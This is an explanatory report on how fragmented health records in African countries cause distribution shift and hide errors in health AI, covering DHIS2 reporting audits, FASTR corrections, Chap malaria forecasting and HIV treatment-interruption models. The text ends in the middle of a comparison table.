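# Distribution shift and hidden errors when health AI runs on fragmented data systems

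## How fragmented records cause errors and hide them

Health services use artificial intelligence (AI) to read X-rays and photographs of the retina, to estimate which hospital patients will deteriorate, to forecast malaria cases and, more recently, to give clinicians written advice. Many of these tools depend on data recorded for another purpose, such as treatment, billing or a monthly report to the health ministry. A health information system consists of the people, forms, registers and software that a health service uses to record and report what it does. In many countries this system is fragmented, meaning that its parts exchange data poorly or not at all.

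When health records are fragmented, a model may receive incomplete, late or inconsistent inputs that differ from its training data, which can make it less accurate. The same gaps can also hide its errors, because evidence that the model missed a patient may be in another organization's records or not be recorded at all.

### From paper register to model input

Suppose a woman with a fever visits a rural dispensary in western Kenya, where a nurse tests her for malaria and writes the result in a paper register. The nurse may leave columns blank, and the register may go missing. *Role of surveillance data in detecting malaria outbreaks in an epidemic-prone region* reports that outpatient registers at 12 facilities in Nandi County, Kenya, were 79% complete. *Assessment of the Quality of post-abortion care records* compares registers at 80 facilities in Uganda with the figures in DHIS2, the open-source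 software that many countries use to collect and analyse routine health facility reports. Between 2018 and 2021, agreement never rose above 13.3% for outpatients or 10.7% for inpatients. Some facilities had stored their records badly and could no longer produce them, so the low agreement reflects lost records as well as wrong reports.

At the end of the month, a staff member counts the entries and writes the totals on a summary form. These totals can be too high or too low. In Nandi, four of the 12 facilities had substantially over-reported suspected malaria cases in their monthly summaries, three had under-reported them by more than 30 percentage points, and two matched their laboratory registers exactly. A supervisor who checks only whether reports arrive on time can miss errors in the counts. Facilities in Mozambique submitted 560 of 564 monthly malaria reports electronically, all but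 one of them on time, according to *Improving the Quality and Use of Malaria Surveillance Data*. Yet only 86.1% of the case counts in a separate malaria storage system came within 10% of the paper reports, and that system missed an average of about 26 cases per facility per month. There were also two instances of a facility submitting the same report twice.

If the woman also has HIV, she probably has an electronic health record, a digital record of one patient's care that is usually held by one clinic, hospital or network. *Missed opportunities for digital health data use in healthcare decision-making* (Chepkirui, Dellicour and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 112 facilities in Homa Bay County, Kenya, 102 of which had the national HIV record system. Staff sometimes entered visits after they had taken place. Power cuts, network failures and strikes left gaps, and some staff still had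 to tally their reports by hand. Facilities nearly always assigned the record number manually at the first visit, and a patient could get separate numbers as an inpatient, an outpatient and an antenatal client. Patients who forgot their card risked getting a new file, which would make one person appear as two in the records.

Her blood test may be recorded in yet another system. Homa Bay's referral hospital had laboratory software that exchanged no data with the county's other systems, so a result could reach the clinic's record only if somebody transferred it manually. Richer settings have similar problems. *Health Information Exchange*, a review of research from 2024, describes two large exchange networks in which one source held a patient's laboratory results and another held the medication data.

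Software turns whatever records it can find into a row of model inputs, and it has to put something in every blank. For a study of deaths in intensive care, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) filled a missing laboratory value with the patient's latest result or, if there was none, with the average for that test. This is a normal convention, but it makes a patient whom nobody tested look average. Diagnosis codes can also lag behind new diseases. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) points out that COVID-19 had no code of its own in the international classification until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. *Big Data is not the New Oil* (2021) notes that organisations take different lengths of time to record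 the same events. A single row may therefore combine today's visit with last month's laboratory data.

### Why the systems fragment

Homa Bay had ten digital health systems, nine in active use, and the referral hospital alone ran seven. Non-governmental partners and faith-based organisations supported six of the nine, the county health ministry supported two, and the national ministry paid for the laboratory software. HIV funding paid for the only system that reached nearly every facility, but staff used it almost entirely for HIV patients and kept paper registers for most others.

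Donors and local governments have fairly clear incentives to fund separate systems. A donor who pays for HIV treatment wants software that tracks HIV treatment and has little reason to pay for antenatal records as well. Kenya's counties control their own health budgets and deal directly with vendors, which can produce software that suits local needs but also increases the number of products. National officials interviewed by Chepkirui and colleagues cited weak coordination, missing technical standards and a fear of sharing uncleaned data as further causes.

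Once separate systems exist, people come to depend on them. In Sudan, *Attitudes and practices of Sudan's health sector partners* describes donor-supported programmes for immunisation, HIV and tuberculosis that kept their own reporting alongside DHIS2. Programme staff, grant managers and large donors resisted attempts to merge the data. *Clinical Data Flow in Botswana Clinics* counts more than 18 data collection and reporting systems there, and *Fragmented Data, Fragmented Care* describes sub-systems in Somaliland that depend heavily on outside funding. In *Are global health commitments relevant in low-income countries?*, a commentary from Malawi, Mchenga (2026) warns that donor-funded AI pilots may add to the fragmentation.

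A shared patient identifier would link one person's records across separate systems. Five of Homa Bay's nine active systems relied on numbers that staff made up by hand, three generated their own, and one did both. Only the HIV systems shared a client number. An identifier helps only if staff use it. *Connecting biospecimens and data* describes patients with separate records in a tuberculosis registry, an HIV database, a maternal health programme and a research biobank, and notes that use can be inconsistent even where unique numbers exist. Records can be linked even in a poor country. *Scoping Review of the Models for Case-Based Health Programs in Africa* cites a Rwandan study that joined clinic records, laboratory data, a client registry and DHIS2 into one HIV dataset with a 100% match.

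Reviews of medical AI mention such problems often, but how often depends heavily on how reviewers count. *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026) covered 44 studies and found problems of data quality or local capacity in 36 (82%), of infrastructure in 34 (77%) and of fragmented records in 30 (68%). Its tables seem to list several titles twice under different years, so the percentages may be inaccurate. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) found infrastructure constraints in only 54 of 275 publications (20%), but it relied mainly on titles and abstracts, which leave little room to discuss data systems. *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Kaushik, Barcellona and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 22 studies and interviews with 15 people in Thailand,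 where inconsistent data systems and limited staff time were among the main obstacles to sharing data for AI.

These counts show how often researchers mention a problem, not how many patients got a wrong result from a model because of a bad record. Xu and colleagues state that their review cannot show that fragmentation caused the other weaknesses they found. Few systems have been deployed, so there is also little opportunity to observe harm. Of the 475 studies in *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries*, 3% involved clinical use and five came from low-income countries.

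### Distribution shift, with and without a change in patients

Developers train a model on past cases. Each case has inputs (X), such as age, test results or an image, and a label (Y), the recorded outcome used to train or check the model. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how inputs and labels occur together. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sets out the three standard forms. Below, P₁ stands for the original data and P₂ for the data in use.

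- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs: P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X), while P₁(Y | X) = P₂(Y | X). A hospital trains a model on elderly patients and uses it on younger ones, but a given set of findings still carries the same risk.
- **Label shift** is a change in how often the outcome occurs: P₁(Y) ≠ P₂(Y), while P₁(X | Y) = P₂(X | Y). An outbreak makes a disease more common, but ill people look as they did before.
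- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome: P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₂(Y | X), while P₁(X) = P₂(X). New guidelines give the same findings a different diagnosis.

Outbreaks and ageing change patients' health, but a change in record-keeping can produce all three forms of distribution shift even when the patients and their health stay the same.

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional health-care provider in the United States whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. Federal data put the true share of adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at places such as a pharmacy or a football stadium, and nobody had told the provider. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the share of patients marked as vaccinated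 would jump.

The effect of that jump on a model depends on how the record codes missing answers. If it has separate values for "vaccinated", "not vaccinated" and "unknown", the new question moves people out of "unknown", so P(X) changes. The risk for each of the three values stays the same if the gaps arose at random or depended only on fields that staff always completed. Zhou and colleagues prove that this is covariate shift and that the best possible model does not change.

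Now suppose a blank counts as "not vaccinated". In an invented example, 80 of 100 people have had the vaccine, but the records show it for only 40. Severe illness affects 1% of vaccinated people and 5% of unvaccinated people. The 60 people with a blank include 40 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated people, so their average risk is (40 × 1% + 20 × 5%) / 60, or 2.3%. A model trained on these records will predict that risk for people with a blank. Once the clinic asks everyone, only the 20 unvaccinated people still have a blank. Their risk is 5%, but the model still predicts 2.3%. P(X) and P(Y | X) have both changed, although nobody's health has changed. Zhou and colleagues show that this is neither covariate shift nor label shift, so the standard corrections for those two do not apply.

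In theory, a change in which fields are left blank can increase a model's error without limit. In one example, a clinic and a laboratory record the same measurement in separate fields, and blanks are stored as zero. If the clinic's field is almost always blank in the training data, the best linear model relies on the laboratory's field alone. At a site where the laboratory's field is the one almost always blank, that model does no better than predicting the average outcome for every patient. In a second example by Zhou and colleagues, where one field influences the other, the model can do worse than the average prediction by any margin.

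Duplicated or missing files can cause label shift. If patients who test positive visit more often and staff open second files for them, the dataset holds more positive records than there are positive people, so P(Y) rises. P(X | Y) does not change as long as the duplication is unrelated to the patients' other characteristics. P(Y) falls when positive patients' files move into a disease programme's own software and drop out of the general records.

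Redefining a label is enough to cause concept shift. When specialists replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, they moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. A patient with the same measurements could have sepsis under one definition but not the other. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) proposes the terms "annotation shift" for changes in labelling policy and "acquisition shift" for changes in scanner or imaging protocol.

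Butler and colleagues argue that in health care several parts of the joint distribution usually change at once. One reason is that gaps in clinical records are rarely random, because clinicians decide which tests to order. Jeanselme and colleagues use the term clinical presence shift for a change in when and what staff record, which alters both the observed inputs and their relation to the outcome. They studied 31,692 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Patients admitted at weekends who went on to do well had undergone fewer kinds of test than similar patients admitted on weekdays. When the researchers applied models trained on weekday patients to weekend patients, the model that had learned the testing pattern together with survival held up better than those that ignored the pattern. Many developers instead discard information about timing and missing tests, hoping that the model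 will then work better in new settings. The finding comes from a single hospital, and the change from weekdays to weekends is small compared with a move between countries.

The right remedy for a shift also depends on its cause. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs differ and reweight the training data to resemble the new patients, a common response to covariate shift. Reweighting barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors that produce different readings for the same patient, and the readings need calibration. This is an example of infrastructure shift, which is distribution shift caused by how people and software record, extract and deliver data rather than by a change in patients or care. Researchers in Michigan have measured its effect on one hospital infection model.

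Some shifts can be detected without labels. Guan and colleagues describe monitoring that compares recent model inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set limit. The vaccination question would trigger this alarm at once, but a pure concept shift would not, because the inputs, and therefore the outputs, would look the same as before. Detecting a concept shift requires finding out what was actually wrong with the patients.

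### Measuring accuracy when only flagged patients get tested

Evaluators check a model against a reference standard, which is the test or expert judgement they treat as the true answer. Most models produce a score and flag people who score above a threshold for action, such as a further test. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

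AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it can stay high while the predicted risks become inaccurate. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years in which ranking remained stable while the predicted risks drifted away from patients' actual outcomes. They also describe a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which will under-predict risk at a hospital where 20% do. If ill patients look the same at both hospitals, the odds of sepsis are 2.25 times as high at the second, and a patient with a predicted risk of 30% there has an actual risk of about 49%.

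Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide for rare conditions. If 2% of people are ill, a model that flags nobody is right 98% of the time. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy and the F1 score, both popular in image analysis, can change substantially when disease becomes more or less common.

All of these figures are specific to the place and period in which they were measured. Local validation means measuring a model's accuracy on the patients, equipment and records of the place that will use it. In a silent trial, a hospital checks the model before using it by running it on live data without showing staff the output. This can expose a broken data feed, and because staff don't see the output, it cannot influence who gets tested. Estimating sensitivity still requires finding out whether people the model did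 not flag have the condition.

In ordinary use, health AI usually faces partial verification, which means that only some patients, usually those the model flags, get the confirmatory test used as the reference standard. Unflagged patients go home without it, so missed cases go unseen.

A hypothetical programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 2%, or 200, are ill. Its model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 180 of the ill and 980 of the 9,800 who are well, 1,160 people in all. Later, confirmed cases drop from 180 to 120. The model's sensitivity may have fallen to 60%, or the model may be as good as before and the prevalence of the disease may have fallen to 1.33%.

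| | At the start | Sensitivity falls to 60% | Prevalence falls to 1.33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 200 | 200 | 133 |
| People flagged | 1,160 | 1,100 | about 1,107 |
| Ill people among those flagged | 180 | 120 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 15.5% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Ill people missed | 20 | 80 | 13 |

The programme's records cover only the flagged people, and for them the last two columns are practically identical. The difference of seven flags is well within chance variation, which moves the total by about thirty from one round of 10,000 to the next. Even with more data, the records could not distinguish the two cases. As shares of everyone screened, they yield only two quantities, ill people flagged, which is prevalence × sensitivity, and well people flagged, which is (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). These are not enough to determine prevalence, sensitivity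 and specificity separately. In this case, a drop in specificity from 90% to 89.93%, along with the fall in sensitivity, would reproduce the third column exactly.

Managers will probably prefer to believe that there are fewer cases, because that is what a disease programme hopes to see. They can check this only with results from people whom the model did not flag. Without such results they face an oversight gap, in which a model makes errors that the people responsible cannot find in any record available to them. If sensitivity has fallen, 60 more ill people than before have gone home without a further test. Another clinic may diagnose some of them months later, but under a different patient number and in a different programme's software, so the people who run the model will not hear of it.

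## Monthly facility reports in DHIS2 and the forecasts built on them

DHIS2 mostly stores counts rather than patient records. For each facility and month, it holds one number per item, such as the confirmed malaria cases at one health centre in March, and it adds these numbers up by district, region and country. Ministries plan with the totals, and the University of Oslo centre that develops DHIS2 now offers tools that forecast disease from them. If the number of clinics reporting or the accuracy of their counts changes, a forecast can go wrong even though the amount of malaria has stayed the same.

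### How a register becomes a district total

In *A roadmap for using DHIS2 data to track progress*, Farnham, Loss and colleagues (2023) describe the same monthly tally from paper registers in Burkina Faso, Ghana, Mozambique and Tanzania. Somebody then enters the totals from the summary forms into DHIS2. In most countries trained staff also compare the forms with the registers, every month in some places but only once or twice a year in others, depending on resources.

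In Malawi, any facility with electricity, a computer and internet access could in principle enter its own data. In practice, according to Aron and colleagues (2024), facilities often fill in paper forms from each programme's registers, and data clerks and programme coordinators take the forms to a district office for entry. There are about 30 monthly reports, six quarterly ones and a weekly one for disease surveillance. Most of Neno, the rural district that the researchers studied most closely, has no tarred roads and is hard to reach in the rainy season. Malaria usually peaks around then, so reports may be most likely to arrive late when there are the most cases to report.

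Three measures describe the quality of these reports:

- **Completeness** = reports received / reports expected.
- **Timeliness** = reports received by the deadline / reports expected. Malawi's deadline for a monthly report is the 15th of the following month.
- **Consistency** is agreement between figures that ought to match. Auditors often express it as a verification factor, which in the Malawi study is the figure in the report or in DHIS2 / the figure in the register × 100%. A result above 100% means over-reporting, and the study accepts anything from 90% to 110%.

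Suppose a district expects 100 reports and receives 90, of which 72 arrive on time. Completeness is 90% and timeliness is 72%, but FASTR, a Global Financing Facility programme that helps ministries analyse routine data, describes timeliness as a share of the units that did report, which would give 80%. If the registers list 200 malaria cases and the reports list only 150, the verification factor is 75%.

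A report can arrive with blank rows, so FASTR also measures completeness for each item. A verification factor of 100% shows only that staff copied the register correctly. If a nurse never wrote a patient down, the register, the report and DHIS2 will all have the same count, which will be too low.

### What audits have found

Aron and colleagues followed Malawi's reports from January 2016 to December 2022 nationally (1,266 facilities reporting to DHIS2), in the South West Zone (seven districts), and in Neno (15 facilities and about 153,000 people). Malawi's target is 85% for both completeness and timeliness.

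Completeness rose at all three levels but generally stayed below the target nationally and in the zone. Neno passed the target for monthly reports in 2019 and for weekly reports in 2020, but not for quarterly reports. Timeliness also improved, but only Neno's monthly reports reached 85%, in 2021 or 2022 (the paper gives both dates).

Weekly completeness fell in 2020, both nationally and in the zone. COVID-19 was disrupting services, and DHIS2 failed in Malawi between March and August that year. The study did not examine how the failure affected the stored data. A low count from those months is not enough to tell whether there were fewer patients, fewer reports or lost data.

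The health ministry and the charity Partners In Health assessed Neno's data four times between 2020 and 2022. Each assessment compared three months of figures for two items across the registers, the reports and DHIS2. Facilities correctly reported how many premature babies they started on kangaroo care (prolonged skin-to-skin contact), but DHIS2 contained only 39% of the reported number. For resuscitated babies, the reports matched the registers exactly, but DHIS2 again held too few. For fully immunised children, the reports fell short of the registers, and data entry then raised the figure to as much as 119% of the reported number. DHIS2 held more cases of tuberculosis and child wasting than the registers did. For confirmed malaria cases and teenage pregnancies, the counts differed by no more than 10% at each step.

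Aron and colleagues conclude that most discrepancies arose between the register and the paper report. But the errors in the figures for kangaroo care and resuscitation were introduced later, at data entry, so a supervisor comparing only registers and paper reports would have missed them.

The malaria result is encouraging for malaria forecasting in Neno. But it comes from a single check of January to March 2021, and Partners In Health has worked with the government there since 2007, supplying stationery and training clerks. The audits in Nandi, Kenya, and in Uganda found far larger discrepancies.

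It is sometimes unclear what a count refers to. Farnham and colleagues found a DHIS2 system with separate items for HIV/AIDS cases, HIV-positive patients and HIV-positive test results, and could not tell whether each covered new or existing cases. An analyst who replaced one item with another would change the label a model is trained on, even though the names look interchangeable.

### Checks, corrections and the errors that pass

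DHIS2 can catch some mistakes during data entry. Validation rules compare related entries, for example by checking that confirmed malaria cases do not exceed the number of people tested. Outlier detection flags counts far from the usual range. Farnham and colleagues found that local staff often made limited use of such tools. Even when staff use them, plausible wrong numbers get through. If someone skips a page of the register, the counts of tests and cases both fall, so cases still do not exceed tests and the validation rule does not flag the error.

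Analysts also told Farnham and colleagues that they could not tell a facility with no cases from one that had not reported. One reason may be a storage setting. According to the *DHIS2 Climate & Health Academy 2026 Wiki/AI*, a technical guide drafted by an AI tool, DHIS2 ignores zeros to save space unless an administrator has marked them as significant for a given data item.

FASTR applies further checks after the data have reached DHIS2. Ministries in Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Ghana and several other countries have used FASTR to track health services. Its *Data quality assessment (DQA)* describes how it looks for unusually high counts. For each facility, FASTR calculates the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of monthly counts from their median, using only the months at or above the median. It flags a count above 100 if the count lies more than 10 MADs from the median or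 makes up more than 80% of the facility's total for the year.

These limits are generous. A clinic with a median of 150 cases and a MAD of 12 would have to report more than 270 before the first rule flagged it. If the same clinic reported 60 cases by mistake, neither rule would flag it, because 60 is below 100. Analysts can tighten the limits, but that produces more false alarms.

FASTR also compares related items by district. For example, a district should report at least 95% as many first antenatal visits as fourth visits. This check can catch an error in one of the two counts, but not a missing clinic, because that clinic's first and fourth visits are both missing. FASTR classifies clinics as inactive if they have not reported for at least the last six months of the series, and excludes them from the completeness rate. This is sensible if the clinics have closed. But if 30 of 100 clinics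 are still open and have stopped reporting, reclassifying them as inactive raises completeness from 70% to 100%.

After these checks, FASTR's *Data quality adjustment* replaces outliers and missing months with the average of the three months before and the three months after. If that isn't possible, it uses the average of the next six months, then of the previous six, and finally the facility's overall average. For outliers, but not for missing months, it can also use the value from the same month of the previous year. It does not adjust deaths or any item that never exceeds 100 in a month.

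This works well for a steady service such as vaccination and less well for malaria. Suppose a clinic treats 100, 150, 300, 500, 320, 160 and 110 malaria patients in seven successive months. If the peak month's report is missing, the method fills in the average of the other six, which is 190, instead of 500. The newest months matter most for a forecast, but no later months exist to include in their averages, so the method uses the previous six. At the start of a malaria season, those will usually be too low. A real outbreak could also exceed the outlier limit, and the method would then smooth it away. FASTR acknowledges in its documentation that the averages may miss rapid changes, and it keeps four versions of the data (uncorrected, corrected for outliers, corrected for gaps and corrected for both) so that analysts can see how much a result depends on the corrections.

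### Forecasting with Chap and the Modeling App

Chap is an open-source platform that runs forecasting models on data from DHIS2. Health staff use it through the Modeling App. According to DHIS2's website, the models range from simple seasonal baselines to deep learning. Staff can test a model on past data, produce forecasts (for example, for each district over the next three months), and set an alert for forecasts above a local threshold. Countries can run the platform and its models on their own servers, whereas many earlier projects required them to send data abroad. According to DHIS2's page on AI, the tools are experimental.

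DHIS2's *Chap data format* requires three columns: the period, the location and the number of cases. Some models also use rainfall, temperature or population. An analyst could add the reporting rate. Without it, the data do not show whether a district total comes from 70 clinics or 95.

Blanks are also ambiguous, because they can mean either that there were no cases or that no report was filed. *Evaluation & prediction*, a guide to Chap, sets up a dengue forecast for the 18 provinces of Laos using monthly data for 2023 and 2024, or 432 province-months. Its companion page, *with curl*, finds dengue counts for only 360 of them and advises users to pass the data on unchanged because Chap can handle missing values. Chap will run on these data, but the two kinds of blank should lead to different forecasts.

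DHIS2 (2025) describes two malaria forecasting projects that Mozambique had before Chap. The national public health institute ran its models by hand, separately from DHIS2, and the malaria programme did not use the forecasts routinely. The health ministry had another model, whose output appeared on a DHIS2 dashboard. When the Oslo team read the model's code, they found that the climate data feed had stopped working, so a model designed to use weather data was forecasting from past malaria counts alone. Officials had not yet been able to evaluate how well it worked. In Laos, an early-warning model produced potentially useful results for dengue and less accurate ones for diarrhoeal diseases, but the country did not adopt it. The Oslo team has an interest in describing such problems because it presents Chap as the solution, but the broken climate feed is a specific fault and a clear example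 of infrastructure shift.

The UDSM DHIS2 Lab showed Chap's forecasting app at a meeting on malaria and climate data in Tanzania in January 2025. In DHIS2's workshop exercise *Monday Afternoon*, participants compare two models on Laotian dengue data from 1998 to 2010. DHIS2's 2025 account mentions several rounds of field testing with country teams but gives no accuracy figures for Chap's forecasts in routine use.

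Users measure accuracy by backtesting, which means having the model forecast months that have already passed. DHIS2's *eval Command Reference* describes the default procedure. With 36 months of data, Chap trains a model on months 1 to 27 and has it forecast months 28 to 30. Chap then adds month 28 to the history and has the model forecast months 29 to 31. The seventh and last forecast covers months 34 to 36.

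One score for these forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x cases, y is the count that facilities reported, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is its distance from y. The Winkler score is better when the forecast range is narrow, but adds a penalty when y falls outside that range. DHIS2's *Evaluation Pipeline* calls the reported counts "ground truth". Chap therefore uses the reports both as the model's input and as the label against which it checks the model.

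### When fewer reports look like less disease

In a hypothetical district, 100 clinics each treat 20 malaria patients a month, for a total of 2,000 cases. At first 95 clinics report, but after the district loses a data clerk, only 70 reports a month reach DHIS2. A simple model forecasts each month's total as the average of the previous three.

| | Reporting rate of 95% | After three months at 70% |
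|---|---|---|
| True cases | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases in DHIS2 | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| Forecast for the next month | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| Next month's reported total | 1,900 | 1,400 |
| Error against the reports | 0 | 0 |
| Error against true cases | 100 (5%) | 600 (30%) |

The forecast shows a 26% fall in malaria that never happened, yet it gets a perfect score. A model that correctly predicted 2,000 cases would appear to be wrong by 600, so staff who compared the two models in Chap would choose the one that predicted the false fall.

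When the reporting rate first drops, the problem is briefly visible because the model forecasts 1,900 malaria cases and DHIS2 receives 1,400. But the same gap would appear if malaria had declined and the model had failed to predict it. When the district hires a new clerk, reporting recovers and the total jumps back to 1,900, which looks like an outbreak.

A real outbreak may meanwhile go unnoticed. Suppose the district has set its alert at 2,200 cases and malaria rises by 30%, to 2,600. At a reporting rate of 95%, DHIS2 would show 2,470 cases, well above the alert. At 70%, it would show 1,820, fewer than before the clerk left. More complex models would react somewhat differently, and rainfall data might help some of them, but a model trained and scored on the reports has no direct evidence of the missing cases.

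Analysts can correct the total if they know the reporting rate. Countdown to 2030's *How to assess the quality of aggregated routine health facility data* gives a formula:

N(adjusted) = N + N × (1/c − 1) × k

N is the reported total, c is completeness and k is the assumed volume of services at the clinics that did not report, relative to those that did. With N = 1,400, c = 0.70 and k = 1, the adjusted total is 2,000, which is correct. With k = 0.5 it is 1,700, and with k = 0, which means the non-reporting clinics treated nobody, it remains 1,400. Analysts cannot determine k from the reports. Countdown to 2030 advises them to consult people who know the country's health system, and for a single district somebody could telephone the 30 non-reporting clinics.

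A simpler comparison needs no assumption about k. The 70 clinics that reported in both periods had 1,400 cases before the change and 1,400 after it, so the apparent decline comes entirely from the clinics that stopped reporting. This comparison requires facility-level data, not just the district totals that go into Chap.

Chap lets users mask a known reporting outage so that the model does not train on it, but the masked months cannot fall in the evaluation window, which by default is the last nine months of data. After a recent outage, users therefore have to shorten the evaluation, end the data earlier, or score the forecast against the bad counts. The mask has a start and an end but no location, so it apparently covers every district, including those that reported normally.

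Late reports cause a related problem. Suppose only 70% of reports have arrived when staff make a forecast, and the figure later rises to 95%. Unless somebody saved a copy of the earlier data, a backtest run the next year will test the model on more complete data than staff had, and may overstate the model's accuracy.

### Does using the data improve them?

Ministries cannot wait for perfect reports before they plan. FASTR argues that poor quality should not prevent data from being used, and that using data and giving feedback is the first step toward improving them. This is plausible, because a clinic has little reason to report accurate figures if nobody reads them. Farnham and colleagues similarly suggest that feedback and access to DHIS2's analysis tools may encourage facility managers to improve their data. Some programmes have successfully paid facilities for accurate reporting, without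 tying the amount to the number of cases, but this has been hard to sustain.

*CIHR Course Week4 Data Cleaning*, a set of teaching slides, points out that analysts can still detect unusual values in imperfect data if the bias is consistent. A district whose reporting rate is always 95% will show a rise or fall in malaria quite accurately. The problem in the invented district arose because its reporting rate changed, which often happens in routine data, as it did in Malawi in 2020.

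Neno provides some evidence on whether using data improves its quality. After each assessment, programme leads, district managers and the data team discussed the findings at a review meeting, similar to a data-use workshop, and agreed on what to do. They began to monitor reports systematically, remind facilities of deadlines and chase late submissions. By the end of the period, reporting completeness was higher in Neno than in the country as a whole. But completeness of Neno's monthly reports had already passed 85% in 2019, before the first of the four assessments, and national completeness was also rising. Aron and colleagues do not credit the assessments with the improvement, since other organisations may have contributed. They also cannot show whether the counts became more accurate, because each assessment checked different items.

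Other researchers are more confident that assessing and using data improves its quality. FASTR's documentation cites supporting work from Rwanda and from KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, and Aron and colleagues cite a study of five African countries that found assessments stimulated improvements. Review meetings probably improve completeness and timeliness, because a manager can see which report is missing and call the clinic. Accuracy is harder to improve, because somebody has to check the reported counts against the clinic's register. Mozambique's malaria reports were nearly all on time, but their case counts still contained substantial errors.

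Forecasts may make data use less effective at improving data quality. People correct data when they notice that something looks wrong, but in the invented district the forecast and the reports agree perfectly. Staff at a review meeting who saw only these two figures would find nothing to discuss. If they also saw the reporting rate next to the forecast, they would have a reason to ask why 25 clinics had stopped reporting.

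### Digital records in Tanzania and Zimbabwe

Electronic patient records could eventually replace the monthly tally, because software can count cases directly from the records. Tanzania and Zimbabwe have both partly made this change.

In October 2026, The Citizen's *Government connects 222 public health facilities to digital records system* reported that Tanzania had linked the 222 facilities through a platform for exchanging patient information. A month earlier, the government was still working to integrate digital systems in primary care, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026). *Paper records slow Tanzania's digital health push* describes a study of six facilities where infrastructure failures and skill gaps were delaying the move away from paper.

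Tanzania has nevertheless added AI to its outbreak surveillance. According to DHIS2's AI page, a tool that sorts incoming alerts cut the average sorting time for most of them from 36 hours to almost nothing. In its first months, the tool worked through 85% of a backlog of more than 15,000 reports. The page gives no figures for how often it dismissed a real outbreak.

Zimbabwe's national record system, Impilo, was running in 1,254 of a planned 1,900 facilities, according to *Zimbabwe AI Strategy Doesn't Mention Existing Health Records* (Vota, 2026). The government began building Impilo in 2015, and an exchange links it to DHIS2 and to laboratory systems. The national AI strategy launched in March 2026 does not mention Impilo and assigns the digitisation of health records to a new data platform, which Vota regards as a plan to build a second system. Because the strategy would leave sensitive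 data within ministries, the platform could in principle draw on Impilo instead of duplicating it, but the health ministry is not in the working group that will design the data-sharing rules.

Even a successful move to electronic records can disturb a forecast. If Zimbabwe starts drawing its monthly totals from Impilo, a clinic's malaria count may rise or fall when it stops tallying by hand. With 646 facilities still to convert, analysts will need the date of each switch to tell whether a change in the count comes from the new system or from a change in disease.

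## HIV clinics: when a missing record looks like a lost patient

People with HIV need antiretroviral therapy for life because the drugs suppress the virus but do not remove it. Programmes try to find patients who are about to stop treatment and offer them counselling, calls or home visits. This work takes staff time, so researchers in several African countries have trained models to predict which patients are most at risk of stopping.

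These models use the records of individual patients, unlike forecasts built on monthly totals. But a clinic's records cover only what happens at that clinic. When they show no return visit, they rarely show whether the patient stopped treatment, moved to another clinic or died. Sometimes she did come back and nobody entered the visit.

### Models that predict interruptions

*Predicting Treatment Interruption Among People Living With HIV in Nigeria* (Ogbechie, Fischer Walker and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained and tested on the records of 136,747 patients who started therapy in two Nigerian states between January 2005 and February 2021 and had received a 30-day supply of drugs. Patients were labelled as having interrupted treatment if they did not return for a refill within 28 days of the scheduled date. On a random 20% of patients held out for testing, the model had a sensitivity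 of 81% and a specificity of 88%, and 83% of the patients it flagged had a recorded interruption. Results were similar for 1,107 patients who started therapy later in 2021.

The team built the model into the clinics' electronic record system and tried it at 10 facilities from April to July 2022. Patients with a predicted risk of 50% or more were to get closer monitoring and psychosocial support. But by then most new patients in Nigeria were receiving a 90-day supply, which the model was not designed for. It scored only 25 people in 15 weeks. The highest predicted risk was 25.7%, so nobody received the extra support, and the trial could not show whether the model prevents interruptions.

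A 2026 review, *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy*, reports that interruptions fell from 58.6% to 14.2% after the model's introduction. But those figures compare patients who started therapy before 2017 with patients who started between October 2019 and February 2021, and the fall happened before the field test began.

In *Use of machine learning in predicting continuity of HIV treatment*, Ijaiya, Troncoso and colleagues (2025) trained a second Nigerian model, which relied mostly on past attendance and the locations of patients and clinics. They also cite a model by Stockman and colleagues for Mozambique, which combined clinic records with geographic data and satellite images. *Applying machine learning and predictive modeling to retention and viral suppression* describes a South African model based on records from two districts.

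| Country | Records | Outcome | Accuracy | Use in care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, two states (Ogbechie and colleagues) | 136,747 new patients, 2005–2021 | No refill within 28 days of the due date | Sensitivity 81%, specificity 88% | Scored 25 patients, flagged none |
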